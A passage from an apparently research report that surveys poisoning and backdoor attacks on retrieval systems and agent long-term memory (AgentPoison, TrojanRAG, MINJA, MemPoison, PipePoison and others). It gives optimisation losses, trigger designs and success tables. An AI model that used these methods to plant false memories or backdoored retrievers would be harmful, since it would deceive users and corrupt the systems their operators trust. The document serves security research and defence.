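| Question A with trigger (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.80 | −0.28 | 0.99 |
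| Question B (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Question B with trigger (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

If the system retrieves only one record per question, it returns a clean record for each of the two questions without the trigger and the planted record for both with the trigger. The attacker did not need to know either question. One planted record can serve many questions because there are no clean records in that region. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves far more empty space.

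Chen and colleagues turn this idea into two losses:

L_uni = −(average distance from triggered requests to the centres of the clean clusters)

L_cpt = average distance from triggered requests to their own mean

The search minimises L_uni + λ × L_cpt, where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes triggered requests away from clean records, and the second pulls the triggered requests closer to each other. In the invented example, the trigger raises the similarity between questions A and B from 0.80 to 0.96. The search also favours triggers that produce the harmful action and fit naturally into the request.

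Both terms mattered in the tests. With GPT-3.5 and one type of retriever, removing the first term reduced retrieval success for the driving agent from 80% to 57%. Removing the second reduced it to 63%. The main results for the same set-up were:

| Agent | Planted records | Retrieval success | Final harmful effect | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
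| Driving | 20 among 23,000 | 80.0% | 56.8% | 91.6% | 91.1% |
| Question answering | 4 among 10,000 | 65.5% | 58.6% | 66.7% | 65.7% |
| Health records | 2 among about 700 | 98.9% | 58.3% | 73.0% | 72.9% |

On the health records agent, an earlier corpus-poisoning method did almost as well as AgentPoison at retrieval, at 96.9%, but lowered the agent's accuracy without the trigger to 67.9%. On the question-answering agent, it lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 55.6%. AgentPoison's main advantage over this method is therefore that it better preserves accuracy when the trigger is absent.

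The abstract slightly overstates the attack's results. Its average attack success rate of above 80% measures retrieval, not the final effect. It also gives a poisoning rate below 0.1%, but two records among about 700 is nearly 0.3%.

Triggers optimised on one embedding model often worked on others, including an OpenAI model available only through an online interface, so the need to read the embedding model's parameters may limit attackers less than it seems. The trigger's exact wording matters more. Inserting three random letters into it cut retrieval success for the driving agent from 80% to 47%.

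### TrojanRAG: a retriever trained to respond

AgentPoison searches for a trigger that suits an existing retriever. In TrojanRAG, the attacker picks the trigger first and trains the retriever to respond to it. TrojanRAG's researchers were all at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

A language model writes texts that support the attacker's chosen answers. The attacker then trains the retriever on a mixture of ordinary and triggered questions, using a contrastive loss, which rewards the retriever for placing a question near its matching text and away from other texts. In simplified form,

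L = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/α) / Σ exp(s(q, d)/α) ]

Here s is the similarity score, d⁺ is the text that question q should retrieve, the sum runs over the candidate texts, and α controls how sharply the loss separates them. Because d⁺ is the correct passage for an ordinary question and a planted text for a triggered one, the same training teaches the retriever to work normally without the trigger and to return planted text with it.

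Cheng and colleagues trained separate backdoors for different kinds of question, such as "who", "where" and "when", to keep the backdoors from interfering with one another. Within each kind, many triggered questions lead to one fixed answer. This makes the backdoor easier to train but probably less useful for deception, because one person's name is an implausible answer to most "who" questions.

The researchers tested two sorts of trigger: rare letter combinations that only the attacker would type, and stock phrases that a user might type without knowing about the attack. The system retrieved five passages for each question. These are the exact-match results on Natural Questions for four language models of similar size:

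| | Vicuna | LLaMA-2 | ChatGLM | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer, clean system | 5.0% | 1.5% | 57.0% | 2.5% |
| Attacker's answer, rare trigger | 90.0% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Attacker's answer, stock phrase | 89.0% | 88.5% | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| Correct answer to clean questions, clean system | 42.0% | 40.8% | 43.5% | 50.5% |
| Correct answer to clean questions, rare-trigger retriever | 39.3% | 36.8% | 40.4% | 49.4% |
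| Correct answer to clean questions, stock-phrase retriever | 43.8% | 41.5% | 45.7% | 44.3% |

Stock phrases worked about as well as rare triggers on this dataset. On HotpotQA they were weaker, at 61% to 67% compared with 74% to 78% for rare triggers. ChatGLM matched the attacker's answers 57% of the time even on a clean system, an outlier that makes the gain for that model look much smaller.

Cheng and colleagues say their backdoored system performs comparably to a clean one on clean questions. This is roughly true, but accuracy with Gemma fell by six points in one case. An operator who ran the old and new retrievers on the same questions could notice such a drop, though they might attribute it to ordinary differences between models.

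The attack also requires the planted texts to be in the database. The researchers consider an attacker who publishes the retriever and its knowledge as a package for updating language models. They list open collections, such as search engines, as a subject for further work.

### Shared retrievers as a way in

An attacker who cannot break into a company's servers may still be able to publish a retriever that the company downloads. In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), a team led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology with a co-author in Japan, give some evidence that developers rely on models from strangers. They found that text encoders account for more than 45% of model downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One popular multilingual embedding model, bge-m3, had at least 355 fine-tuned variants and 67 versions compressed to run on smaller machines.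 A Korean variant had more than 85,000 downloads.

Developers have good reason to use such variants, since a version adapted to Korean or to legal documents may retrieve better than the original. File formats such as safetensors guard against hidden executable code, but not against weights that produce manipulated rankings.

In DisarmRAG, the attacker edits a retriever for a specified question, so the attack needs no trigger. The edited model stayed within 1% of the original on a standard retrieval benchmark. The attacker never accesses the victim's servers, but the victim has to choose the altered model. Download counts show that people use community variants, but they don't show that anyone would use one from an unknown attacker.

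When a backdoor attack leaves the corpus unchanged, the attacker's chance of getting a retriever installed replaces P(written), the chance of getting text into the corpus. TrojanRAG requires the attacker to both get a retriever installed and add text to the corpus. A company that indexes only its own manuals might be well protected against planted documents but still install a compromised retriever.

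### Ordinary words in agentic search

In agentic search, a language model can search several times before it answers. It reads the first results, writes a new query and decides when to stop. A backdoor that works in the first search could fail in the second because the query has changed.

Xu, Hua and Xiao, from Shenzhen MSU-BIT University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, tested whether a compromised retriever could keep its influence across an agent's repeated searches. In their system, every search combines the user's original question with the agent's latest query, so a trigger in the question reaches the retriever each time. A system that sent only the agent's own query might drop the trigger after the first step.

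The researchers left the Wikipedia corpus unchanged and used a search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one retriever to respond to a common noun, another to a question word and a third to a punctuation mark. About 9% of the training examples contained the trigger and rewarded the retriever for returning an irrelevant passage. They measured the answers' F1 score, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer.

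On questions without the trigger, the backdoored retrievers changed the F1 score by at most 1.9 points. Adding the trigger lowered the score by 19 to 31 points. The losses were larger on HotpotQA, probably because the agent needed several pieces of evidence and could lose any of them.

The team also tested 90 unmodified questions that already contained the trained noun. On these questions, the backdoored retrievers scored between 14 and 35 points lower than the originals. The largest drop, on HotpotQA, was from 56.4 to 21.7. An ordinary user could therefore have activated the backdoor by asking a normal question containing that noun.

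In another experiment, the researchers trained the retriever to return one existing article, about a cathedral in Italy, whenever the noun appeared. The article reached the top three results in every search for at least 99.8% of triggered questions, but appeared for only about 2% to 3% of clean questions. The answers got worse and the agent searched about one extra time per question, although the training did not aim for longer searches.

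A third backdoor did aim to prolong the search. Its most intense version increased the average number of searches by 78% to 88% and the time to answer by 80% to 126%, and lowered the F1 score by 24 to 29 points. An attacker could use it to raise a service's costs without making the system give a particular false answer.

Further training on clean examples did not remove the backdoor. In the best HotpotQA result from 5 to 30 rounds of retraining, the score was still only about 25 on triggered questions, compared with 56 on clean ones. Adapting a downloaded retriever to a company's own documents may therefore leave a backdoor in place.

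### PR-Attack: a switch in the prompt

Jiao and Yang are at Tongji University in Shanghai, and Wang is at Columbia University in New York. In their attack, the attacker adds one text to the corpus for each target question and also supplies the prompt the system uses. The attacker wants the model to give the target answer when the trigger is present and the correct answer otherwise, so that the planted text attracts little attention.

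In the paper's example, an attacker plants a text in advance but leaves the trigger off. The attacker switches it on soon after an earthquake, when false claims about the earthquake's cause could spread quickly.

For each target question Q, the attack tries to make both of these statements true:

LLM(Q, Top-k(Q), trigger) = target answer

LLM(Q, Top-k(Q)) = correct answer

The trigger appears outside Top-k(Q), so it does not affect retrieval. The retriever can return the planted text for the target question at any time, and the trigger determines only whether the model follows that text. PR-Attack therefore combines poisoning for known questions with a backdoor in how the model uses retrieved text, and it does not fully meet the definition of a retrieval backdoor. An operator who inspected the retrieved passages could find the planted text even when the trigger was absent and the answers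 were correct.

Jiao and colleagues tested six models with between one and seven billion parameters, with five texts retrieved per question. Their attack, limited to one poisoned text per question, succeeded on 91% to 100% of targets across three datasets. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 51% to 86% under the same limit, and an attack through the prompt alone succeeded on 8% to 88%.

With the trigger absent, the attacked systems answered 84% to 97% of questions correctly, compared with 62% to 92% for ordinary RAG systems. The attack appears to improve accuracy, probably because the attacker trains the prompt to give correct answers to the target questions when the trigger is absent. The results do not separately show accuracy on questions outside the target set, which would be a better test of the second requirement.

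The researchers call their assumptions mild, since websites already sell prompts and anyone can edit Wikipedia. But the prompt in their experiments includes a soft prompt of 15 trained vectors, and training them requires gradients from the language model. Prompts sold on websites are normally plain text. The assumptions fit a malicious service provider, which the researchers list as a possible attacker, much better than a stranger selling prompts to users of a commercial chatbot.

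### Who would type the trigger?

A rare string is unlikely to appear in normal questions, which helps a backdoor stay hidden. It also means that the backdoor may never activate. The chance of success needs another factor:

P(success) = P(installed) × P(trigger appears) × P(retrieved given trigger) × P(adopted given retrieved)

"Installed" means that whatever the attack needs in advance is in place, whether planted text, a compromised retriever or both. The second factor is 1 in experiments that insert the trigger into every test question.

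AgentPoison's threat model gives the attacker access to the agent's memory and embedding model, but does not specify how the trigger would enter another person's request. An attacker who could edit the request might have easier ways to misuse the agent. The attack makes more sense if the agent searches its memory using text from outsiders, such as a form or a message.

In PR-Attack, the attacker controls the prompt. This works if the attacker hosts the prompt and can change it later, but someone who has sold a fixed prompt cannot switch on its trigger when, for example, an earthquake happens.

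Cheng and colleagues describe three scenarios for TrojanRAG. In the first, the attacker types the trigger and spreads the false output on public platforms, or manipulates a system that compiles statistics on things such as film reviews. The review case is more convincing, because an attacker who only wants to spread a rumour could write it without the system's help. In the second, unsuspecting users type a stock phrase the attacker chose in advance. In the third, the attacker or users deliberately seek harmful content, and the retrieved text helps overcome the model's refusal.

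Long and colleagues use grammatical errors in users' questions as the trigger. They trained retrievers on examples with 27 types of error, taken from corrected essays by learners of English. When a later question contains an error, the retriever favours planted passages that also contain errors. People writing in a second language would presumably activate such a backdoor more often than others. The team is led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, with co-authors at Zhejiang University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, so it falls outside this report's definition of a Chinese group.

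Removing the need to type a secret trigger makes the attack harder to set up. The attacker must plant roughly 10,000 passages, or 0.048% of a corpus of about 21 million, and also get altered examples into the retriever's training data.

The common noun in *Backdoor in the Loop* avoids some of this difficulty. It occurs in 0.8% of questions in the trivia dataset TriviaQA and 3.0% of those in MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. If a service received 10,000 similarly worded questions a day, 80 to 300 of them would activate the backdoor without any action by the attacker, who could not control who asked them.

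### When the trigger is a common topic word

When the trigger is a common term, the definition may not distinguish a backdoor from ordinary poisoning. An attacker who wants to influence every question about a political party could use the party's name as the trigger. Planting many slanted passages about the party could have a similar result, since the retriever would return them for questions about the party but not for unrelated questions.

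BadRAG, an attack described in the survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025), comes close to this case. The attacker collects terms connected with a topic, such as the offices and policies associated with the US Republican Party, then optimises passages to score highly for questions containing those terms and poorly for other questions. The more of the topic's vocabulary the attacker collects, the less the attack depends on any particular word.

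Two tests can help distinguish a backdoor from topic-wide poisoning. The first replaces the suspected trigger with a synonym while keeping the question's meaning. A slanted passage that is relevant to the topic should still rank well, but a backdoor tied to the original word should stop working. The second keeps the word but changes the subject, for example by using "republican" in a question about ancient Rome. A backdoor tied to the word should still activate, but a slanted passage about a modern party should no longer rank well.

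By these tests, a common word can still be the trigger for a true backdoor. The article about the Italian cathedral appeared for questions on many subjects because the retriever had learned to connect it with a noun. Restoring the original retriever would remove that connection. A slanted passage about a political party would probably rank well with either version.

The distinction is weaker when the attack consists only of passages. If the passages rank highly for nearly every way of asking about a topic, "topic-wide poisoning" is the more accurate name, even if the attacker began with a list of triggers. The survey by Xu and colleagues also includes attacks that target unseen questions about a concept without using a trigger. The AGGD attack searches for a passage that the retriever will return for questions on many unrelated subjects.

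Common triggers also weaken the second requirement. Long and colleagues warn that a trigger that occurs too often would make a backdoor easier to notice, but overall accuracy is a poor way to detect one. With one of the backdoored retrievers that Xu, Hua and Xiao tested on TriviaQA, accuracy fell by about 16 points on questions that naturally contained the trigger noun. If such questions make up 0.8% of the total, average accuracy falls by only about 0.13 points. At 10%, it would fall by 1.6 points, which is still less than the largest change that backdoor training caused on clean questions. An operator would have a better chance of finding the backdoor by comparing the old and new retrievers on groups of questions that share a word.

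## Planting false entries in an agent's long-term memory

In the AgentPoison experiments, the attacker's records entered memory exactly as written. In many current agents, however, a language model picks out what seems worth keeping from a conversation and rewrites it before saving. A planted text can lose its trigger, its false claim or both in the process. The attacker also has to reach a memory that somebody else uses, since misleading one's own assistant achieves little.

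### What an agent does to a text before saving it

Documents in a corpus are split into chunks but mostly keep their original wording. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with three memory systems that developers add to agents. Mem0 extracts facts from a conversation and updates the facts it already holds. LangMem converts conversations into structured records, and A-Mem writes tagged notes and links them to one another.

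If a user tells a travel assistant, "Book the hotel near the station this time, and I've gone vegetarian, by the way," the assistant might save only "User is vegetarian", because the hotel request applies to one trip. If an attacker's message had a trigger in one clause and a false claim in another, the assistant could likewise discard the trigger as noise or save the two as separate notes. A later question containing the trigger would then retrieve a note without the false claim.

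*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent comes to write to memory. It may obey a direct request to remember something, or follow a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful. It may summarise its history when the session ends or when the text exceeds what the model can hold at once. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill. The outside text dictates what the agent saves only in the first case. Although Huawei is a Chinese company, this report does not count the team as a Chinese group because it works at Huawei Canada, with a co-author at the University of Waterloo.

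Agents also differ in how they read their memory. Hermes, an open-source agent, loads its saved notes into its standing instructions at the start of each session, so a false note reaches the model whatever the user asks. OpenClaw, another open-source agent, searches its memory only when the model decides to call a search tool, and a false note must then rank among the top-k results to be retrieved.

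A false entry can also lead to new ones. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026), a benchmark from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft, tracked planted instructions through series of tasks. An agent that acted on a planted instruction sometimes recorded what it had done, which created new entries containing the same instruction. In one test with A-Mem, about 63% of the later sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one of these new entries. Deleting the original entry may therefore leave the instruction in memory.

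### Writing, retrieval and use

Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), all at Shandong University in China, distinguish three kinds of attack success in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*. Writing succeeds if the saved memory preserves the attacker's claim, even in different words. Retrieval succeeds if an entry derived from the planted text appears in the results for a later question. Use succeeds if that entry shifts the agent's answer or action toward what the attacker wanted.

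Corpus experiments treat the probability that the text was written as 1. For agent memory, that probability has two parts:

P(success) = P(agent reads the text) × P(claim survives storage) × P(retrieved) × P(used)

Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Memory experiments measure some or all of the last three factors, but researchers generally give the text to the agent directly, which sets the first factor to 1.

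A success rate can mislead when it counts only the cases in which an earlier step succeeded, as the results of Dash and colleagues show. They ran the 3,240 test cases of their benchmark, MPBench, on OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. Their attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent saved the malicious instruction. Their retrieval success rate is the share of those saved instructions that the agent followed in a later session. The last column of the table multiplies the two rates to give the share of all cases in which the agent both saved the instruction and later followed it.

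| Agent and type of planted text | Saved | Followed later, if saved | Saved and followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, direct command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% |
| OpenClaw, command that waits for the user to agree | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% |
| OpenClaw, false fact without a command | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Hermes, direct command to remember | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Hermes, command that waits for the user to agree | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
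| Hermes, false fact without a command | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |

By the measure in the middle column, direct commands are three times as effective on OpenClaw as commands that wait for agreement, but they do slightly worse over the whole process. The choice of agent matters far more than the type of command. Dash and colleagues attribute this to Hermes's looser rules for saving and its automatic loading of memory. These features also help an agent on long tasks.

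Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, a review led from the Shanghai company MemTensor, that an attack called InjecMEM succeeded 76.6% of the time once the agent had retrieved the planted entry, but only 35.6% overall. The agent must therefore have retrieved the entry in fewer than half of the attempts.

The names of these measures also vary between papers. In the Shandong study, an entry counts as retrieved even if it no longer contains the false claim, so the retrieval rate can exceed the writing rate. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) tests one memory-poisoning attack on 13 language models, alongside prompt injection, a backdoor in the agent's planning and combinations of attacks. The 84.30% success rate in its abstract is the highest average among all these attacks, not the rate for memory poisoning.

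### MINJA: writing to memory through conversation

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drops AgentPoison's assumption that the attacker can write to the database. In its attack, MINJA, the attacker only has to converse with the agent. Like AgentPoison's targets, the agent reuses its past requests and reasoning as worked examples. The researchers work at Michigan State University, the University of Georgia and Singapore Management University.

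The attacker chooses a victim term, such as one patient's ID, and a target term, such as another patient's ID. The attacker wants the agent to look up the second patient's prescription when someone later asks about the first patient's. The model would probably not follow a saved example that switched patients without explanation, so the attacker takes an ordinary request and adds text that leads the agent to write a step linking the two IDs itself.

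The added text makes the saved request look unlike the ones other users will send, so MINJA repeats the request with less of that text each time. The agent keeps producing the linking step because it sees its own earlier reasoning as an example. By the end, memory contains a normal request followed by misleading reasoning, and the retriever can easily match that request to other users' normal requests.

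The researchers tested a shopping agent, a health records agent and a question-answering agent, all using GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attempts to place a malicious record in memory succeeded, and the attack produced the intended reasoning 76.8% of the time. The only trigger needed in the victim's request was the chosen term, which the victim would use anyway.

MINJA still depends on two features of the system, one of which is a memory bank shared by all users. Dong and colleagues say shared memory is common and cite a ChatGPT setting named "Improve the model for everyone". However, a setting for improving a model does not show that the assistant retrieves one person's saved notes for another. They also say an attacker could get around separate memories by hijacking an account, but someone who controls the victim's account has many other ways to do harm.

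The other feature is that the agent uses the user's feedback after each request to decide whether to save the record. During the injection, that user is the attacker, who can approve the poisoned record. A system that let someone else review new records would be harder to attack this way.

### MemPoison: getting past selective storage

MINJA's records contain a chain of reasoning, and a memory system that extracts short facts may break the chain up. MemPoison tries to produce an entry that survives extraction. Wang's first affiliation is North China Electric Power University in Baoding, and his co-authors include researchers at Tencent and Tsinghua University. (Gao and colleagues gave the same name to a separate benchmark in 2026.)

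Like AgentPoison, MemPoison uses a trigger and needs an embedding model that the attacker can inspect, here a local surrogate. The attacker cannot insert, edit or delete entries directly. The method has three components, each aimed at a different way of losing the attack:

- **A semantic bridge** joins the trigger and the false claim in one statement where each depends on the other. The memory system is then less likely to discard the trigger or save the two separately.
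- **Entity masquerading** makes the trigger resemble a name, because language models usually copy names unchanged when they rewrite a text.
- **Joint embedding optimisation** gives texts containing the trigger their own region of the embedding space, as AgentPoison does.

The last two components correspond to three losses, which in general form are:

L_ent = −average log P(the trigger's tokens belong to a name)

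L_conc = average of ‖E(x) − μ‖²

L_iso = average of max(0, δ − ‖E(x) − c‖)

Here x is a text containing the trigger, E is the surrogate embedding model, μ is the mean embedding of the triggered texts, c is the centre of a cluster of ordinary memories, and δ is a minimum distance the attacker chooses. The first loss falls as a name-recognition model scores the trigger as more likely to be a name. The second falls as the embeddings of triggered texts move closer together.

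The third loss penalises a triggered text only when it is closer than δ to ordinary memories. If δ is 1.0, a distance of 0.7 adds 0.3 to the loss, and any distance above 1.0 adds nothing. AgentPoison's corresponding loss rewards extra distance without limit. MemPoison uses the name loss to propose changes to the trigger and the other two losses to choose among them, so a change that helps retrieval should still leave the trigger looking like a name.

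#### Results on three memory systems

Wang and colleagues built a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent. Each began with 2,000 ordinary memories, and the attacker normally added one false entry in a single conversational turn. The researchers then asked each agent 100 test questions. The table gives the success rate for the whole attack, averaged over the three agents. "Simple joining" places MemPoison's trigger beside the false claim without a bridge.

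| Attack | Ordinary RAG store | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple joining | 68% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentPoison, adapted to conversation | 55% | 15% | 1% | 1% |
| MINJA | 27% | 18% | 2% | 7% |
| MemPoison | 95% | 90% | 80% | 93% |

Attacks that worked moderately well on a store that keeps text unchanged almost always failed on LangMem and Mem0. Simple joining used the same trigger as MemPoison but scored zero because it lacked the bridge. LangMem saved both the trigger and the claim 59% to 74% of the time, yet a triggered question never returned the poisoned entry first.

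These three memory systems saved a false claim with no trigger 87% to 100% of the time, but the claim did not affect the answer to any test question. Getting a claim saved is evidently the easy step if the attacker does not need a particular string to be saved with it.

On Mem0, removing the name loss also lowered average success from 93% to 55%, and removing the loss that pulls triggered texts together lowered it to 35%. Across all the main tests, accuracy on questions without the trigger stayed within four percentage points of the clean agent's or improved.

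The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MINJA, which normally builds up several records over repeated requests, while the default in the MemPoison tests was one entry from one turn. An adapted version of MINJA succeeded 40% to 53% of the time on Mem0 in the Shandong tests, compared with 3% to 14% in the MemPoison tests, but the Shandong researchers also delivered the text through a tool, used different tasks and retrieved five memories. Older attacks probably do succeed less often on selective memory, but how much less depends on how researchers adapt them.

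#### Unknown embedding models and defences

An attacker may not know which embedding model the victim uses, so Wang and colleagues optimised triggers on one model and tested them on others, using eight models in all. Many pairs gave high success rates, but triggers transferred less well to aMPNet. They found that the attack tended to work better on models that give unrelated texts fairly similar embeddings. When other embeddings are close together, a tight cluster of triggered texts may stand out more easily.

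All eight models retrieve by embeddings alone. The researchers acknowledge that the trigger might transfer less well to a system that combines embeddings with keyword search, which they did not test.

In tests, a filter that rejects entries with high perplexity cut MemPoison's success rate from 88% under the loosest threshold to 40% under a strict one. The strict threshold also discarded useful memories, so accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 86% to 71%. A different defence rewrote both the memory entries and the users' questions. It almost eliminated successful AgentPoison attacks, but MemPoison still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time, depending on the model that did the rewriting.

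The most encouraging result for defenders came from Hermes, where the same language model answers questions and decides what to save to memory. With Claude Opus 4.6, the false medical recommendation entered memory 20% of the time and changed the answer 12% of the time. The rates were 83% and 71% with GPT-5.4, and 100% and 96% with GPT-4o. When Claude only answered questions and separate software managed the memory, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may be better at keeping harmful claims out of memory than at resisting those already stored.

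This suggests developers should take as much care over the model that writes memories as over the one that responds to users. A cheap model used for summaries could weaken an otherwise cautious agent. But the Hermes test used only medical recommendations, and claims that sound less dangerous might get past Claude more often.

### A memory shared by a team

In the Hermes test, the researchers both entered the false preference and asked the later questions. The test shows that an entry can persist across sessions, but not that an entry planted by an attacker can reach a different person.

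Wang and colleagues give the example of assistants in workplace chat services such as Slack, where one assistant may serve a whole channel and build a shared memory from everyone's messages. A member of the channel, or someone who has taken over a member's account, could add a false statement that the assistant later repeats to other members. Wang and colleagues also mention medical assistants that summarise conversations into records that several care providers read.

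The usual protection is to keep each user's memories separate. Lin and colleagues express the rule for retrieval as

R(q, π, M) ⊆ { m in M : π is in scope(m) }

An agent's memory system can limit retrieval to entries that the person asking is authorised to read. In the MemLeak study, Lin and colleagues report that separate stores or a check on each entry's owner stopped the system from returning one user's memories to another in experiments with synthetic users. The study concerned leaks of private information, but the same barrier should stop a MINJA attacker who relies on a shared memory bank.

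The rule would not protect the team in Slack from the attacker's entry, because everyone in the channel is authorised to read the team's memory. Giving each member a separate memory would block the attack but also remove the reason for having a shared assistant. A team could instead show who supplied each remembered fact, or require a second person to confirm a change to something important, such as a supplier's bank details.

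The attacker in this case is already a team member or controls a member's account, and so has much less access than a database administrator but far more than a stranger.

### Text that the victim's own agent reads

A stranger can bypass the barrier between users by putting a false statement in a web page, shared document or email that the victim's agent reads and remembers. The entry then belongs to the victim, so an ownership check does not detect it.

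Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) of New Mexico State University assume in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that the memory store is isolated, that nobody can tamper with it and that the user's account is secure. In their attack, GhostWriter, the attacker sends an email to an office assistant that automatically processes incoming messages. The attacker might write that a colleague has a new address, and the agent would later use that address when the user asked it to write to the colleague.

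Across five agents and four language models, GhostWriter placed the malicious content in memory about 98% of the time and activated it about 60% of the time on average. An email attacker has an advantage over someone who publishes a web page, because the agent in this scenario reads every message but might never find the page. However, a spam filter might remove the message before the agent reads it.

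The Shandong researchers studied text that an agent encounters while using a tool. Across four earlier attacks and four memory systems, they found that changing the text to improve retrieval lowered the rate at which it was written to memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. When storing the text, the memory systems also removed some of the words that helped retrieval. The retriever returned 93.1% of the original texts when the researchers placed them directly in memory, but only 77.9% after the memory system had processed them.

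Their attack, PipePoison, practises on local copies of agent systems and works on whichever stage is holding it back. If w, r and u are scores between 0 and 1 for writing, retrieval and use, the losses are

L_write = 1 − w

L_retrieve = w × (1 − r)

L_use = w × r × (1 − u)

In an invented example, a text scores 0.4 for writing and 0 for retrieval. The writing loss is 0.6 and the retrieval loss is 0.4, so the first step is to try to get more of the claim into memory, even though retrieval has failed completely. Retrieving a note that did not contain the claim would be of little use. If later scores were 0.9 for writing, 1 for retrieval and 0.3 for use, the use loss would be largest, at 0.63.

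Zang and colleagues tested 300 tasks on twelve combinations of agent framework and memory system. Each memory held 1,000 ordinary entries, including the correct answers. PipePoison wrote the claim into memory 76.1% of the time on average and changed the agent's behaviour 73.4% of the time. The best earlier attack changed behaviour 54.3% of the time. An adapted version of GhostWriter reached 32.0%, which suggests that its high rates with email do not carry over to every memory system and task.

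These averages assume that the attacker has practised on a local system with the same configuration as the victim's. When the agent framework, memory system, language model and embedding model all differed from those used in practice, the attack still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time without querying the victim. The researchers normally delivered the planted text as one of three items returned by a tool. With ten items, the success rate fell to between 47% and 52%, so reading more items gives an agent some protection. These rates don't account for the chance that the tool never returns the attacker's page.

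Since an ownership check cannot help here, an operator needs to know where each memory came from. Zang and colleagues tested labels that marked memories from tools as untrusted. The labels lowered the attack's success rate from 67–73% to 51–56%, mostly by making the agent less willing to use what it retrieved. A system that looked for contradictions between memories worked better, lowering the rate to 41–48%. The attacker had not prepared for any of these defences, so one who expected them might succeed more often.

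As with corpus poisoning, filters designed to catch prompt injection often miss plain false statements. The best detector Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of planted texts with recognisable signs of an attack, such as commands or conspicuous repetition, but only 43% of those without such signs.

### How long a false entry keeps its influence

Memory poisoning is worrying partly because one successful entry could affect an agent for months. The evidence on this is mixed. After 40 rounds of ordinary conversation, MemPoison still succeeded at least 90% of the time when a question contained its trigger. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that stayed in memory until session 100. Without defences in the memory system, these attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85% with GPT-5-mini. These are the highest rates across several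 memory systems, so they do not describe a typical one.

MemoryDojo measures the influence of a planted instruction on whatever task comes next. Yang and colleagues placed one malicious instruction in the result of a tool and let the agent continue with ordinary work in email, travel, banking and workplace chat. In their hardest test, the agent's memory already held about 50 earlier conversations. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Luna:

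| Memory system | Planted content saved | Later tasks affected | Task series affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 97.6% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

The figures in the last two columns are compatible because each series contains many tasks. An agent that misdirects one payment in 50 has a low error rate, but the user still loses the money. Four of the five systems saved at least part of the planted content almost every time, but saving it was a poor predictor of later harm.

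Letta's result is the most surprising because, without the earlier conversations, it had been the most vulnerable system. In those tests, which used shorter series of tasks from a single domain, an optimised instruction affected 46% of Letta's later tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories changed what Letta added to its core memory, the part always included in the model's input. A test that starts with an empty memory could therefore make Letta look like the most vulnerable system and fail to show how resistant it becomes with use.

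The gap between MemoryDojo and MemPoison is probably largely due to the trigger. MemPoison's questions contain a string designed to retrieve the false entry, while MemoryDojo's ordinary tasks may have little to do with the planted instruction. The higher persistence figures apply only if a person or a document the agent reads supplies the trigger.

### Reports from outside the laboratory

In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers published a report on "AI Recommendation Poisoning", the term its title uses for manipulating AI memory for profit. Yang and colleagues cite it as recent threat intelligence on how memory can turn a single exposure into lasting behaviour. Dash and colleagues list it as a real-world incident, alongside reports on Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock.

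A company could use this kind of attack to make an assistant remember its product as a user's favourite, and could then benefit each time the user asked for a recommendation. The attack would not need an unusual trigger, because the user would naturally name the type of product. The false preference might also do too little harm for a safety-trained model to reject it, unlike the dangerous medical advice that Claude mostly kept out of Hermes.

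Neither MemoryDojo nor MPBench cites figures from Microsoft's report for how many false entries assistants saved or how many recommendations changed. Those figures are harder to obtain than a count of attempts. An outside researcher can collect pages and links designed to influence an assistant, but needs access to the assistant's stored memory of a user to tell whether it saved a false entry. The researcher must then compare the assistant's answers with and without that entry to tell whether it changed a recommendation.

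## Tests on Chinese-language corpora and Chinese models

An experiment can involve a Chinese research team, a Chinese-built model or a Chinese-language corpus without involving the other two. Much of the poisoning research from China uses English text. The main results for six of the attacks described earlier (HijackRAG, CorruptRAG, AuthChain, Joint-GCG, RIPRAG and AdversarialCoT) come from English collections such as Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. TrojanRAG and *Backdoor in the Loop* also report results on English question sets.

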